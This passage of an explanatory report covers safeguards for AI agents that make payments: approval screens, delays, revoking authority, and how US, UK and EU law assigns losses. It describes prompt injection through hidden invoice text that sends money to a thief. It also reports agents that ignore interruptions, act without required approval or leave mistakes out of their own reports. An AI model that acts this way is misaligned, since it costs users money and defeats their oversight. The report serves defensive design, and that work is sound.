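| What changed | The account number is eight days old. The amount is 22 percent above the average of the last six invoices |
| What is irreversible | Once the payment arrives, the bank can only ask for the money back |
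| Source of the recommendation | An emailed invoice, matched to an order the owner placed. The screen also states whether anyone pays the agent's provider if the payment goes ahead |
| The owner's own rule | "After any change of bank details, I approve the next payment by hand" |
| Alternatives | Pay on the due date in nine days, phone the mill first, or don't pay |

The amount should be the most the other address could later take under a token approval, or the whole commitment under a contract.

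Ordinary software has to build the approval screen from the payment the bank will execute and the bank's own records. If the agent writes the summary, a tricked agent can describe a thief's account as the intended payee's. Any change to the payment after the owner approves it should cancel the approval.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, add that an action can look harmless when the problem lies in an earlier step. In their example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and later asks to send it to the auditor. The tool, recipient and file name in that request all look right.

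They compared four approval screens with 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original rule and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
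| The same facts, organised around the action's combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly went with fewer unsafe approvals, but the improvement from the log to the consequence screen is uncertain because the range of plausible effects includes zero. At $30 an hour, the best screen costs about 14 cents more of the owner's time than the short description. If its advantage carried over to the bakery, the extra reading would save more than it costs on payments above roughly $230. But half the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe, and an owner who sees one unsafe request in a hundred will probably be less alert.

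The screen also depends on the software behind it to detect violations. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built detected 89.2 percent of 120 violations, so a reviewer would have had no warning of about one in nine. They recommend showing missing evidence as missing. If the bank can't confirm the account holder's name, the screen should show that the name is unconfirmed instead of leaving the line blank.

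A designer should leave a row of green ticks off the screen. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75 percent of the time. Participants followed the advice more often when they saw that the AI's assessments of the photos and of the specifications agreed, although agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. An owner who sees that five checks passed may likewise relax, even if none of the checks could detect a false invoice.

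The agent also shouldn't argue for the payment at the moment of approval. Jones and colleagues found conversation much more persuasive than a fixed hint, and flattery was the tactic most associated with success. The owner can ask the agent questions outside the approval screen. The screen shouldn't offer an "always allow" button, since that turns one approval into a mandate with no stated limits.

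A clearer screen can also make people overconfident. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on accuracy. Designers should therefore test how many planted errors people catch, because speed and satisfaction don't measure that.

An approval requirement doesn't help if the agent acts without asking. In one test in *DelegationBench* (2026), the model acted in 2 of 600 cases without the approval its policy required. This rate is low, but the bank can prevent even these failures by refusing any payment that lacks a recorded approval.

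### Approval, a delay or a later review

The owner can check a payment before it goes out, during a waiting period or after the money has moved. These options differ mainly in what happens if the owner does nothing.

| Arrangement | If the owner does nothing | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before the action | No money moves | New payees, token transfers, contracts | Legitimate payments can be late |
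| A delay with a right to cancel | The payment goes out | Larger payments to known payees, if a missed bill would be costly | It fails whenever the owner misses the alert |
| Review afterwards | The payment has already gone | Small payments that the owner can recover | It prevents only repeats |

A delay stops a wrong payment only if the owner sees the alert in time and catches the error. If the owner sees 70 percent of alerts in time and catches 60 percent of the wrong payments among them, the delay stops 42 percent of wrong payments. As with a crypto wallet, the waiting period has to be longer than the owner's likely absence.

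Alerting users when they need to check on an agent matters more than giving them a stop button. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) reports interviews with eight people about an agent whose screen they could take over at any time. Six said they still didn't know when to check. Delegating a task saves little effort if the user has to watch the agent continuously.

The value of reviewing payments after they are made depends on how much sooner the review finds errors. Suppose the bakery recovers 80 percent of a wrong payment it finds within a day, but only 20 percent of one the accountant finds months later. With a 1 percent error rate and a 60 percent catch rate, a daily review that costs 50 cents per payment is worthwhile for payments above about $139. If the owner reads a list at ten seconds per payment, the threshold falls to about $23. Finding an error sooner doesn't recover any money if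 the payment was a token transfer that nobody can reverse.

Later reviews also provide the feedback that people in Jones and colleagues' experiments needed. A monthly statement could list each recommendation the owner accepted and its result, such as the interest a new account paid compared with the agent's prediction. The bank should calculate these results, since an agent that reports on itself can leave out its mistakes.

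### Whether overrides improve the outcome

The evidence gives reason to doubt that letting a user overrule the agent improves the result. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. They attribute this partly to complacency, which leads people to accept bad advice, so the review doesn't prove that overrides themselves do harm. In the used-car experiment, participants who could see that the AI's two assessments conflicted were no better at overriding its mistakes.

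Overriding an AI can lower accuracy even when people reject its wrong advice more often than its right advice. Suppose an AI is right 75 percent of the time, and a person rejects 40 percent of its wrong advice and 30 percent of its right advice. Even if every rejection of wrong advice led to the right answer, accuracy would fall to 62.5 percent. At those rates, overriding would improve accuracy only if the AI were wrong more than about 43 percent of the time.

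Wrongly stopping a good payment may cost a $30 late fee, while approving a bad one can lose the whole amount. Suppose the owner rejects wrong and right payments at the rates assumed earlier, and one payment in a hundred is wrong. Letting the owner stop payments is then worthwhile if the average loss from a wrong payment is more than about 74 times the cost of a delay. With a $30 fee, that threshold is about $2,200. If a stop takes only a minute of checking, the threshold is about $37.

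It should be easy for the owner to stop a payment. Replacing the agent's choice with a different one needs more care, because the replacement can be wrong too. If the agent recommends putting $10,000 in an insured savings account and the owner puts it into a token instead, the owner has taken on a new risk. The owner has the right to do that, but the new payment should go through the same approval screen.

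An override deserves the most suspicion when it allows an action the independent check has blocked. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 800 dangerous commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 of 1,053 commands, compared with 937 for the check alone. A person adds more when they know something the software can't, such as that the mill delivered only half the flour or that the boiler is still broken.

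### Who decides when people and systems disagree

When the user rejects the agent's advice, that decision should be final. The agent may object once, for instance because the electricity company will cut off the supply on Friday. Claude Code usually looks for another way to proceed after a block, which often makes sense in programming. But if a payment agent tries a card after the user has refused a bank transfer, it has ignored the refusal. The check should therefore record the refusal against the invoice and block every other way of paying until the user reopens the invoice.

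The agent should be able to refuse to make a payment, but not to stop the user from making it themselves. If it refuses to transfer $6,000 to an investment firm because it suspects fraud, it should immediately tell the user why, because a silent refusal could leave them believing that the payment had gone out. The user must also have their own login or key so that they can still send the money if the agent refuses.

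A bank may stop a payment that both the user and the agent want. The bank's decision should stand for that payment, and the agent must not split the $6,000 into smaller transfers or use another account. The user should get a reason, a person to speak to and a time by which the bank will decide. Banks earn money on idle deposits, so they should record how often they hold transfers to competitors. A bank that holds those transfers far more often than similar payments to other recipients should have to explain why.

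Two owners of an account may give the agent conflicting instructions. If the agent follows the latest one, the owners can end up repeatedly changing its settings to override each other. A better rule lets either owner stop the agent but requires both to agree before it gets more authority. The account's ordinary rules still govern what the owners can do. If each can make payments alone, one owner can stop the agent from paying the rent and the other can still pay it manually.

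### Easy to narrow, harder to widen

The user, a co-owner, a person the user has named, the bank and the agent's provider should each be able to narrow the agent's authority. Only the user should be able to widen it, after proving their identity again on a screen the agent can't control. For a joint account, both owners should have to do this.

A mistaken stop usually costs much less than a mistaken grant of authority. If an unnecessary stop costs a $30 late fee and a justified one prevents a $3,000 loss, stopping is worthwhile when more than about 1 stop in 100 is justified. Narrowing the agent's authority also doesn't restrict the user, who can still pay by hand.

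The software needs a precise definition of what narrows an agent's authority. Lowering a ceiling or removing a payee narrows it. Replacing one payee with another widens it, even if the amount falls, because money can now go somewhere new. Turning off an alert or extending the expiry date also widens it. Undoing an earlier stop must also count as widening, because otherwise a thief could resume an agent that the user had paused.

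This rule can block urgent action. Suppose a user has borrowed against tokens whose price falls overnight. Unless the agent adds $2,000 of collateral within an hour, the lender will sell the tokens at a $5,000 loss. The agent's ceiling is $500, and the user is asleep. The rule gives the wrong result here because caution costs more than usual.

The user could have prevented this with an emergency clause in the mandate. The clause could allow one payment of up to $2,000, only to that loan, if the collateral falls below a stated level. The user would approve it in advance, without time pressure, and the agent wouldn't need more authority during the emergency.

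This doesn't help with emergencies nobody foresaw. If the user is awake, proving their identity should take a minute or so. If they are asleep, some legitimate payments will fail. That is probably acceptable, because fraudsters routinely invent emergencies and could easily exploit a rule that allowed larger payments in urgent cases.

A hostile party could also misuse the power to narrow the agent's permissions, for example by stopping the agent just before the rent is due. The bank should accept a stop only from someone on the user's list, tell the user at once and show which bills will go unpaid.

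### Revoking authority step by step

The user should revoke an agent's authority at the bank or in the wallet, where the agent's cooperation isn't needed, because telling it to stop isn't reliable. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* lists agents that continue after the user tries to interrupt them, and others that return control only after the consequential action has begun. Yan notes that the agent that deleted a safety researcher's inbox didn't stop when the researcher told it to.

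1. The user presses "stop" in the banking app or wallet, or phones the bank. The bank records the time.
2. The bank marks the mandate as revoked and rejects new proposals. Goodwin recommends that any narrowing or withdrawal take effect before the next transaction.
3. The bank cancels permissions it has issued but the agent hasn't used.
4. The user or the bank cancels every other route, including card numbers, session keys, token approvals and the access of any helper agents.
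5. The bank lists the payments in progress and shows which ones the user can still stop.
6. The user gets a list of bills due in the next month and takes them over.
7. The bank confirms the revocation in writing, which may also affect who bears later losses. The user tells anyone the agent was negotiating with and withdraws open offers.

The user should be able to finish the first step in seconds. The bank's software can then do the next two immediately, but the rest may take hours. If the user only wants to remove the phone company from the mandate, the same steps apply to that payee alone.

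Payments in progress need the most attention, because revoking the agent's authority doesn't bring back money it has already sent.

| State of the payment | What the user can do |
|---|---|
| Proposed, but not yet permitted | Nothing more, because the check now rejects it |
| Scheduled for a later date | Keep it or cancel it. The bank should ask, since cancelling everything could leave the rent unpaid |
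| Sent to the bank's payment system but not completed | Ask the bank to cancel immediately. Some kinds of payment may already be final |
| Approved on a card but not yet collected | Ask the merchant to cancel, and dispute the charge if it goes through wrongly |
| Completed bank transfer | Ask the bank to request the money back |
| Token transfer awaiting confirmation | Try to replace it with another transaction from the same account, which may fail |
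| Confirmed token transfer | Ask the recipient, or an issuer that can freeze the token |
| Contract offer awaiting an answer | Withdraw it before the other side accepts |

The bank shouldn't cancel scheduled payments by default when a user is only changing agents. If the user reports fraud, the bank should hold all scheduled payments, then release the familiar bills one at a time. In either case, it should keep the agent's records, since deleting the agent's account may destroy evidence of what the agent did.

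### Users who are ill, pressured or defrauded

These procedures assume a user who can read a screen and wants to protect their money. A user in hospital may answer no requests for two months. If the agent stopped everything, the rent would go unpaid, but if it carried on as normal, mistakes would build up unnoticed. The user can decide in advance that after, say, two unanswered monthly check-ins, the agent may pay only the rent, utilities and insurance, at their usual amounts. A named relative could stop the agent, but would need legal authority, such as a power of attorney, to give it new powers.

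A user under pressure can pass every identity check, because a check such as a fingerprint shows who is present but not whether someone is giving them orders. For large increases in the agent's authority, a 24-hour delay and an alert to a named person give the user a chance to cancel when they are alone. Removing the named person should also take 24 hours, since a scammer or an abusive partner may ask for that first. If the named person is the abuser, they can cut off the agent but can't use it to take money.

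The usual safeguards can all fail to stop a payment when a fraudster has deceived the user. The user wants to pay, the identity check succeeds, and the agent may have read the same false messages. In the Mills Review's survey, 7 percent of UK adults had little confidence in using AI yet trusted its output uncritically, and they may be especially easy to mislead. The bank's power to hold a payment matters most in these cases because the bank is often the only party that can see other customers' reports about the same recipient.

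The hold also needs to give the customer a chance to question what the fraudster has told them. The bank could phone the customer on a number already on file and ask them to describe the payment in their own words, without the agent's help. If the customer still insists and the bank has no lawful ground to refuse, it may have to make the payment. The agent's authority should still stay frozen until the customer has had time to talk to someone else, to prevent further mistaken payments.

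## Who bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority

Suppose a person lets an agent hire tradespeople, and $2,000 leaves their account for a roof repair. The payment could go wrong in four ways.

1. Bad choice. The mandate allowed up to $2,500, and the agent picked a roofer who does poor work.
2. Excess. The mandate allowed only $1,500.
3. Deception. Hidden text in an emailed invoice led the agent to send the money to a thief.
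4. Late payment. The person revoked the mandate on Monday, and the agent paid on Tuesday.

If the money came from a bank account, the account holder goes without it until someone refunds it. With a credit card, the issuer has paid the merchant, and the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount during the investigation. Who bears the loss in the end depends on the type of account and on what the agent did.

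### Regulation E and the shared password

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which implements it, cover electronic payments from US consumers' accounts. Under Regulation E, a transfer is unauthorised if "a person other than the consumer" initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit (Electronic Code of Federal Regulations).

A consumer is liable for at most $50 of an unauthorised transfer if they report it within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if they report it within 60 days. After that, the cap doesn't cover further transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from a trade group for US retail banks, adds that the bank has to prove a transfer was authorised. According to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer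 Act*, a bank also can't hold the consumer liable unless it has told them about their liability, how to report a problem and which days count as business days. The bank normally has ten business days to investigate, and must credit the account provisionally if it needs longer.

Under the definition, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the "access device" to the person who made it, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, defines an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" that the consumer can use to initiate transfers, so a banking password counts.

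Goodwin considers disputes between users and banks "largely settled". In its view, users who share their login with another person or an AI have to accept the resulting payments, unless they had told the bank that the access was withdrawn or the bank failed to follow its own security procedures. The user would therefore bear the $2,000 loss in the excess case. The Consumer Bankers Association, however, treats it as an open question whether giving an agent access triggers the exception.

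The association's paper also reverses the rule on benefits. It says the exception no longer applies if the consumer benefited from the transfer, but under the regulation a consumer who benefits loses protection. If the roofer in the excess case repairs the roof, the person will struggle to argue that the payment was unauthorised.

### Whether software is a "person"

The copy of Regulation E published by Lexaris defines a person as a natural person or an organisation. Software is neither, so a consumer could argue that the exception for transfers made by a person they gave their password to doesn't cover an AI agent. But an unauthorised transfer must also be made by a person other than the consumer, so if the agent isn't a person, its transfer isn't unauthorised.

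A court could more plausibly treat the agent as the consumer's own tool, like a scheduled payment. It could also treat the company that runs the agent as the relevant person, since an organisation counts as a person. Under either reading, the user bears the loss when the agent exceeds its authority. Goodwin's conclusion therefore looks right for shared passwords, although National Law Review reports that regulators think the law on authorisation and liability may need clarifying.

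The conclusion is weaker for scoped access. An access device has to be something the consumer can use to initiate transfers, and a token that works only for the agent arguably isn't one. If it isn't, the exception wouldn't apply, and the bank would probably have to refund a $2,000 payment that the company's agent made under a $1,500 permission. That would be fair, because a bank that had recorded the limit could have refused the payment.

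### When fraud obtained the access

The regulation's official commentary, which the Consumer Bankers Association cites, removes the exception when someone obtained the access device through fraud or robbery. This clearly helps a person who types their password into thieves' fake agent app. It should also help if hidden text makes a legitimate agent reveal the password to a thief, who then logs in, because the consumer never gave the thief anything.

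The deception case is harder because the thief never had the password, and Goodwin's "largely settled" is too confident for it. The consumer could argue that the thief initiated the transfer and merely used the agent to do it. The bank could answer that the order came through a login the consumer had willingly shared, and that the agent made a mistake. The consumer's argument seems stronger if the hidden text contained both the account number and the instruction to pay. It is weaker if the agent acted on a false invoice, since Regulation E generally doesn't protect people who pay false invoices themselves.

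### Credit cards

Regulation Z limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, and the issuer has to prove that a charge was authorised. The card networks voluntarily reduce the $50 to zero. But a charge is authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this definition arguably covers an agent that goes beyond its instructions.

Giving an agent the full card number may lead others to believe it can spend up to the card's limit. With a single-use number capped at $1,500, a $2,000 charge would fail. Cardholders can also lose a claim of unauthorised use if they benefited from the use. The Consumer Bankers Association cites a 2001 Connecticut case, *Citibank v. Gifesman*, in which a man received $25 a month for letting someone else use his account. He couldn't claim unauthorised use, even if a different person may have made the charges.

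Cardholders, unlike people who pay by bank transfer, can also dispute a purchase that they didn't accept or that the merchant didn't deliver as agreed. If the roofer never turns up, the issuer investigates and credits the account, and in practice the merchant bears the loss. If the roofer did what he promised but was expensive, the cardholder has no such claim.

Goodwin warns merchants that customers who regret an agent's purchase will describe it as a delivery failure. Large merchants can shift this risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small ones seldom have the bargaining power. Target's customer agreement now treats purchases by agents as authorised by the customer, according to Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026).

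### Business payments and wires

The bakery has less protection, because Regulation E covers only consumers. Goodwin explains that commercial payment orders and all wires fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly identical form. The bank and the customer agree on a security procedure in advance. If the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, the payment generally binds the customer, even if nobody authorised it.

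For example, Citi's procedure for a funds transfer may add a phone call or an authorisation code to the usual login. The customer agrees that the procedure is commercially reasonable and isn't meant to detect errors in the instructions. An agent that can read codes on the owner's phone could complete this procedure.

Under Article 4A, the bank must also have complied with any written agreement or instruction from the customer that restricts which payment orders it may accept, a condition Goodwin's summary leaves out. If the bank has accepted a $1,500 ceiling and then sends $2,000, it can't rely on the security procedure to keep the money. A ceiling that appears only in the agent's prompt gives the bakery no claim against the bank.

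A business can also avoid liability for an order if it can show that the order came from an outsider who gained access without help from anyone it had entrusted or from any source it controlled. The bakery's owner could hardly show that if the bakery's own agent had leaked the password.

| Case | Personal account, shared password | Credit card | Business account or wire | Whom the loser may pursue |
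|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad choice | The person | The person, or the roofer if the work wasn't as agreed | The business | The roofer for bad work. The provider only if it broke a promise |
| Excess | Probably the person | Unclear, because of apparent authority | The business, unless the bank had accepted the lower limit | The provider |
| Deception | Disputed | Probably the merchant's side, because nobody repaired the roof | Usually the business, if the bank followed the security procedure | The thief, then perhaps the provider |
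| Late payment | The bank if it had notice, otherwise probably the person | Probably the issuer if it had notice | The bank, if it had notice and time to act | The provider |

In the late-payment case, who bears the loss depends on whom the person told. Under Regulation E, only notice to the bank ends the exception. A person who typed "stop" to the agent on Monday and told nobody else probably bears the loss from Tuesday's payment. If they phoned the bank on Monday, the bank should refund the $2,000.

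### What the banks' new terms can and can't do

| Bank | Terms on a third-party agent's actions |
|---|---|
| Citi, November 2026 | Authorised by the customer, including actions by anyone who later obtains the leaked login |
| Wells Fargo, from 24 November 2026 | Authorised by the customer, who uses the agent "at your own risk", according to National Law Review |
| Chase, from 1 January 2027 | Everything the agent does is authorised, and Chase relies on its instructions as the customer's own, also according to National Law Review |
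| PNC and Citizens | Similar to Citi's, according to TechRadar |
| Ally | A November email warned of significant losses from AI mistakes, according to Black Enterprise. Ally also holds customers responsible for what their AI services do |

Wells Fargo words its notice to customers more mildly, and its approach isn't new. The version of its *Online Access Agreement* (2026) that took effect in May already made customers responsible for transactions by human delegates, including ones the customer "did not want or intend". But the bank also lets customers give those delegates their own login, with permission either to view or to transact. An agent using the customer's password has no separate login and no such limit.

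The Electronic Fund Transfer Act prohibits agreements that waive a consumer's rights under it, so the new terms can't shift a loss to the consumer if the Act puts it on the bank. The May agreement reflects this limit by making the customer responsible "unless prohibited by applicable law". The new terms change little when the Act already leaves the loss with the consumer, as it probably does when an agent exceeds its authority.

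Citi's clause on leaked logins is the most doubtful for consumers. A customer hasn't furnished a password to a stranger who finds it leaked, so the statutory caps on liability should apply. Citi also disclaims any duty to investigate whether an agent's actions were valid, but Regulation E requires a bank to investigate when a consumer reports an error, whatever the agreement says.

A customer who reads in the terms that everything the agent does counts as authorised may still not report the $2,000 payment, even if the bank would have had to refund it. Customers should report the payment promptly and ask the bank to explain in writing why it counts as authorised.

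### Consent and refunds in the UK and EU

In the UK and the EU, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it, in the form agreed with the bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and the payer usually bears at most £35 of the loss in the UK or €50 in the EU. But a payer who was grossly negligent with their security details can bear the whole loss, and a bank would probably argue that giving an agent a password was grossly negligent.

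*What new rules for agentic AI in payments might look like*, an analysis by the UK law firm Pinsent Masons, uses the example of an agent with a budget of £100 a month. The user agreed to the budget but not to any single purchase, so it is unclear which purchases count as unauthorised. The firm suggests that regulators could consider separately whether the user authorised the agent at all and whether each payment stayed within the limits. The company that deploys the agent might take some responsibility for keeping payments within the limits. In the excess case, the person had authorised the agent, but the $2,000 payment went over the limit.

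Strong customer authentication adds another difficulty because, for now, an agent may be able to pass the check when the user isn't there. The bank has to check two of three things: something the payer knows, something they have, and something they are, such as a fingerprint. An agent has no fingerprint, but it could enter a saved password and read a code from the user's phone. Pinsent Masons expects regulators to consider tokens that give an agent limited authority for a limited time.

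UK banks must also reimburse most consumers up to £85,000 when a fraudster tricks them into sending a bank transfer. In the deception case, the fraudster tricked the agent rather than the consumer, so the scheme may not apply. Pinsent Masons thinks the scheme will need to be extended, and that someone will have to decide whether the developer pays when a weakness in the agent allowed the fraud.

One part of the existing rules already suits agents quite well. If a licensed payment-initiation firm starts an unauthorised payment, the customer's bank refunds the customer first, then claims the money back from the firm if the firm was at fault, so the customer doesn't have to work out which company failed. This helps only when the agent's provider is licensed and starts the payment through that route, which excludes agents that log in with a borrowed password.

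Reform is at an early stage. The Mills Review is expected to lead to an FCA review of which firms need regulating. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, named consent, disputes and liability among the biggest issues, and said that relying on a person to check every agent action is "unlikely to be realistic". In the EU, negotiators provisionally agreed a new Payment Services Regulation in November 2025. It would make banks refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank, but it doesn't yet apply.

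### Section 1033 and the missing liability rule

Section 1033 of the US Dodd-Frank Act gives consumers a right to their financial data. In October 2024 the CFPB issued a rule that would have required banks to share this data free with third parties the customer authorises. Bank trade groups sued, a federal court in Kentucky blocked enforcement, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. The CFPB sent a revised proposal to the White House for review in August 2026, according to National Law Review. Open issues include fees and who counts as a customer's authorised representative.

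A new rule under section 1033 could give agents a lawful way to read accounts without a password, but it wouldn't settle the four cases because section 1033 doesn't address liability. It might still influence them. National Law Review suggests that a bank with its own route for agents can more easily argue that sharing a password was unreasonable. That argument may help against a business, but Regulation E doesn't let a bank increase a consumer's liability for carelessness, so the bank still needs the exception for furnished access.

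### Crypto transfers

If the agent pays the $2,000 in tokens from a wallet whose keys the person controls, there is usually no bank to refund it. Unless the recipient or the token's issuer helps, the person can only claim from whoever supplied the faulty agent or wallet. In the late-payment case, the person has to revoke the session key, because there is no institution to notify.

A company that holds the tokens for the customer could be treated more like a bank, but it is unclear how far Regulation E covers crypto. In January 2025 the CFPB proposed applying it to some stablecoin and other crypto accounts, then withdrew the proposal that May. The Consumer Bankers Association warns that agents looking for low fees may choose crypto payments for their users. Paying a roofer $2,000 in crypto could save someone a 3 percent card fee, or $60, but the customer would lose the right to dispute the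 charge if the roofer never appeared. The mandate should therefore specify which payment methods the agent may use.

### Claims against the agent's provider

Even when the bank can refuse a refund, the user may have a claim against the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin sees such claims as the real legal risk because no statute settles them and the outcome depends on what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what is in the records.

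The claim is strongest in the excess and late-payment cases, if the provider promised to enforce a $1,500 limit or received the revocation in time. In the deception case, the provider could point out that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. The person could reply that this known weakness was a reason to put an independent check in front of the payment tool. The claim is weakest when the agent made a bad choice within its mandate, unless the provider hid a commission from the roofer. A human agent normally has to disclose such a conflict and get consent, and concealing it could also count as deception under US consumer law.

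Users may struggle to recover their losses from the provider. The law hasn't settled whether software can be an agent in the legal sense, with duties of loyalty and care. Providers also exclude liability in their terms. PromptArmor's *How Vendors Deflect Liability for AI Risk* quotes the software company Docker, which disclaims all liability for "any action taken" by an AI agent. US courts often reject product liability claims when the only damage is lost money, and the EU's new product liability law, which covers software placed on the market from December 2026, doesn't compensate purely financial losses either.

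Legal fees can also exceed the amount lost. Seven hours of a lawyer's time at $300 an hour costs more than a $2,000 claim is worth. Many providers also require arbitration and rule out class actions. Bankers, lawyers and consumer advocates at a 2025 symposium held by the Consumer Bankers Association doubted that many people would bring small claims. A right to sue therefore gives providers little reason to improve their agents unless a bank or regulator can combine many claims.

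In September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest set out principles for agent commerce. They described the allocation of liability as "unclear and inefficient" and complained that disputes don't involve all the relevant parties, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). They also worried that some providers would favour payment methods with weaker safeguards.

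Banks would benefit from bringing providers into disputes, but their argument has merit. A card dispute involves the issuer, the merchant and their payment companies, but the company whose software chose the purchase may not take part. Bank of America's position is less consistent. It signed principles that describe liability as unclear, yet More quotes its warning to customers who share a login: "you're responsible for activity resulting from that access".

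### Where to put the loss

| Who bears the loss | What they can prevent | How well they can insure or spread it | Effect on the offer of execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Careless mandates and late revocation, but not a faulty model | Poorly. One loss may be a month's rent | Firms offer execution readily and have less reason to make it safe |
| The bank | Payments outside a recorded limit or after notice, but not misuse of a shared password | Well, across many customers | It blocks agents unless it can limit them, charge for the service or recover from providers |
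| The provider | Model errors, weak checks and some prompt injection | Well if it is large, but one faulty update can cause many losses at once | It restricts what agents can do or charges more, and small providers may leave |

Suppose each user has a 1 in 500 chance of one wrongful $2,000 payment a year. A bank with a million such users would expect about 2,000 losses and could budget $4 million a year, or $4 per user, whereas a single household would lose either nothing or $2,000. Now suppose a faulty update makes 1 percent of those users' agents pay wrongly on the same day. The losses would total $20 million, as much as in five ordinary years. A small provider might go bankrupt, leaving its users without compensation.

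Someone who gains $320 to $490 a year from moving idle cash would presumably pay $4 for protection. If banks had to cover every loss, they would probably block more agents, because they would be paying for the agents' mistakes on top of losing deposits. Leaving every loss with users would burden the party least able to inspect the software.

The loss should fall on the party that controlled what went wrong. The user should bear the loss from a bad choice within a mandate they understood. The bank should refund the user at once if it accepted a limit or a revocation and then paid anyway. If a licensed or registered provider's agent exceeded its mandate or followed instructions planted in text it read, the bank should refund the user first and then recover the money from the provider, as with payment-initiation firms. Providers would need insurance or capital to cover these claims, which would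 favour large companies. The user could bear a small share of the loss, say $50, to encourage careful mandates and quick reporting.

This split shouldn't cover agents that use a borrowed password. The bank can't see the mandate, so it can't enforce its limits, and it may have no contract with the provider, which would make the money harder to recover. Existing statutory protections for consumers should still apply.

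### Records that can prove what the user authorised

Under the March 2026 version of Chase's *Digital Services Agreement*, the bank's records of a customer's instructions are binding unless they contain a "manifest error". Citi treats its records as conclusive unless there is "substantial evidence to the contrary". Neither term can shift the bank's burden of proof under Regulation E to the customer, but a customer with independent copies of their instructions is in a much better position to dispute the bank's records.

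| What the parties dispute | Record that helps settle it | Who should keep it |
|---|---|---|
| What the mandate allowed | The signed version in force that day, with its limits and the screen the user saw | User, provider and bank |
| Whether the payment was inside it | The exact proposal, any approval, and the independent check's result and reason code | Provider and bank |
| Whether someone misled the agent | The original invoice or web page, including hidden text, and where the account number came from | Provider, with a copy for the user |
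| When the authority ended | The revocation notice, its time, and the bank's confirmation | User and bank |
| Whether the seller delivered | The order, the receipt, photos and messages | User and merchant |

Goodwin advises providers that a voice prompt or ticked box isn't enough, because the record must show what the consumer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. A signed AP2 mandate would provide much of this evidence for a card purchase. An explanation the agent writes afterwards is much weaker evidence.

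The user should download these records as soon as a payment looks wrong and ask the provider in writing to keep its logs. In the deception case, the original email is the most important record, because a forwarded copy or a screenshot may not include the hidden text that led the agent to send the $2,000 to the thief.
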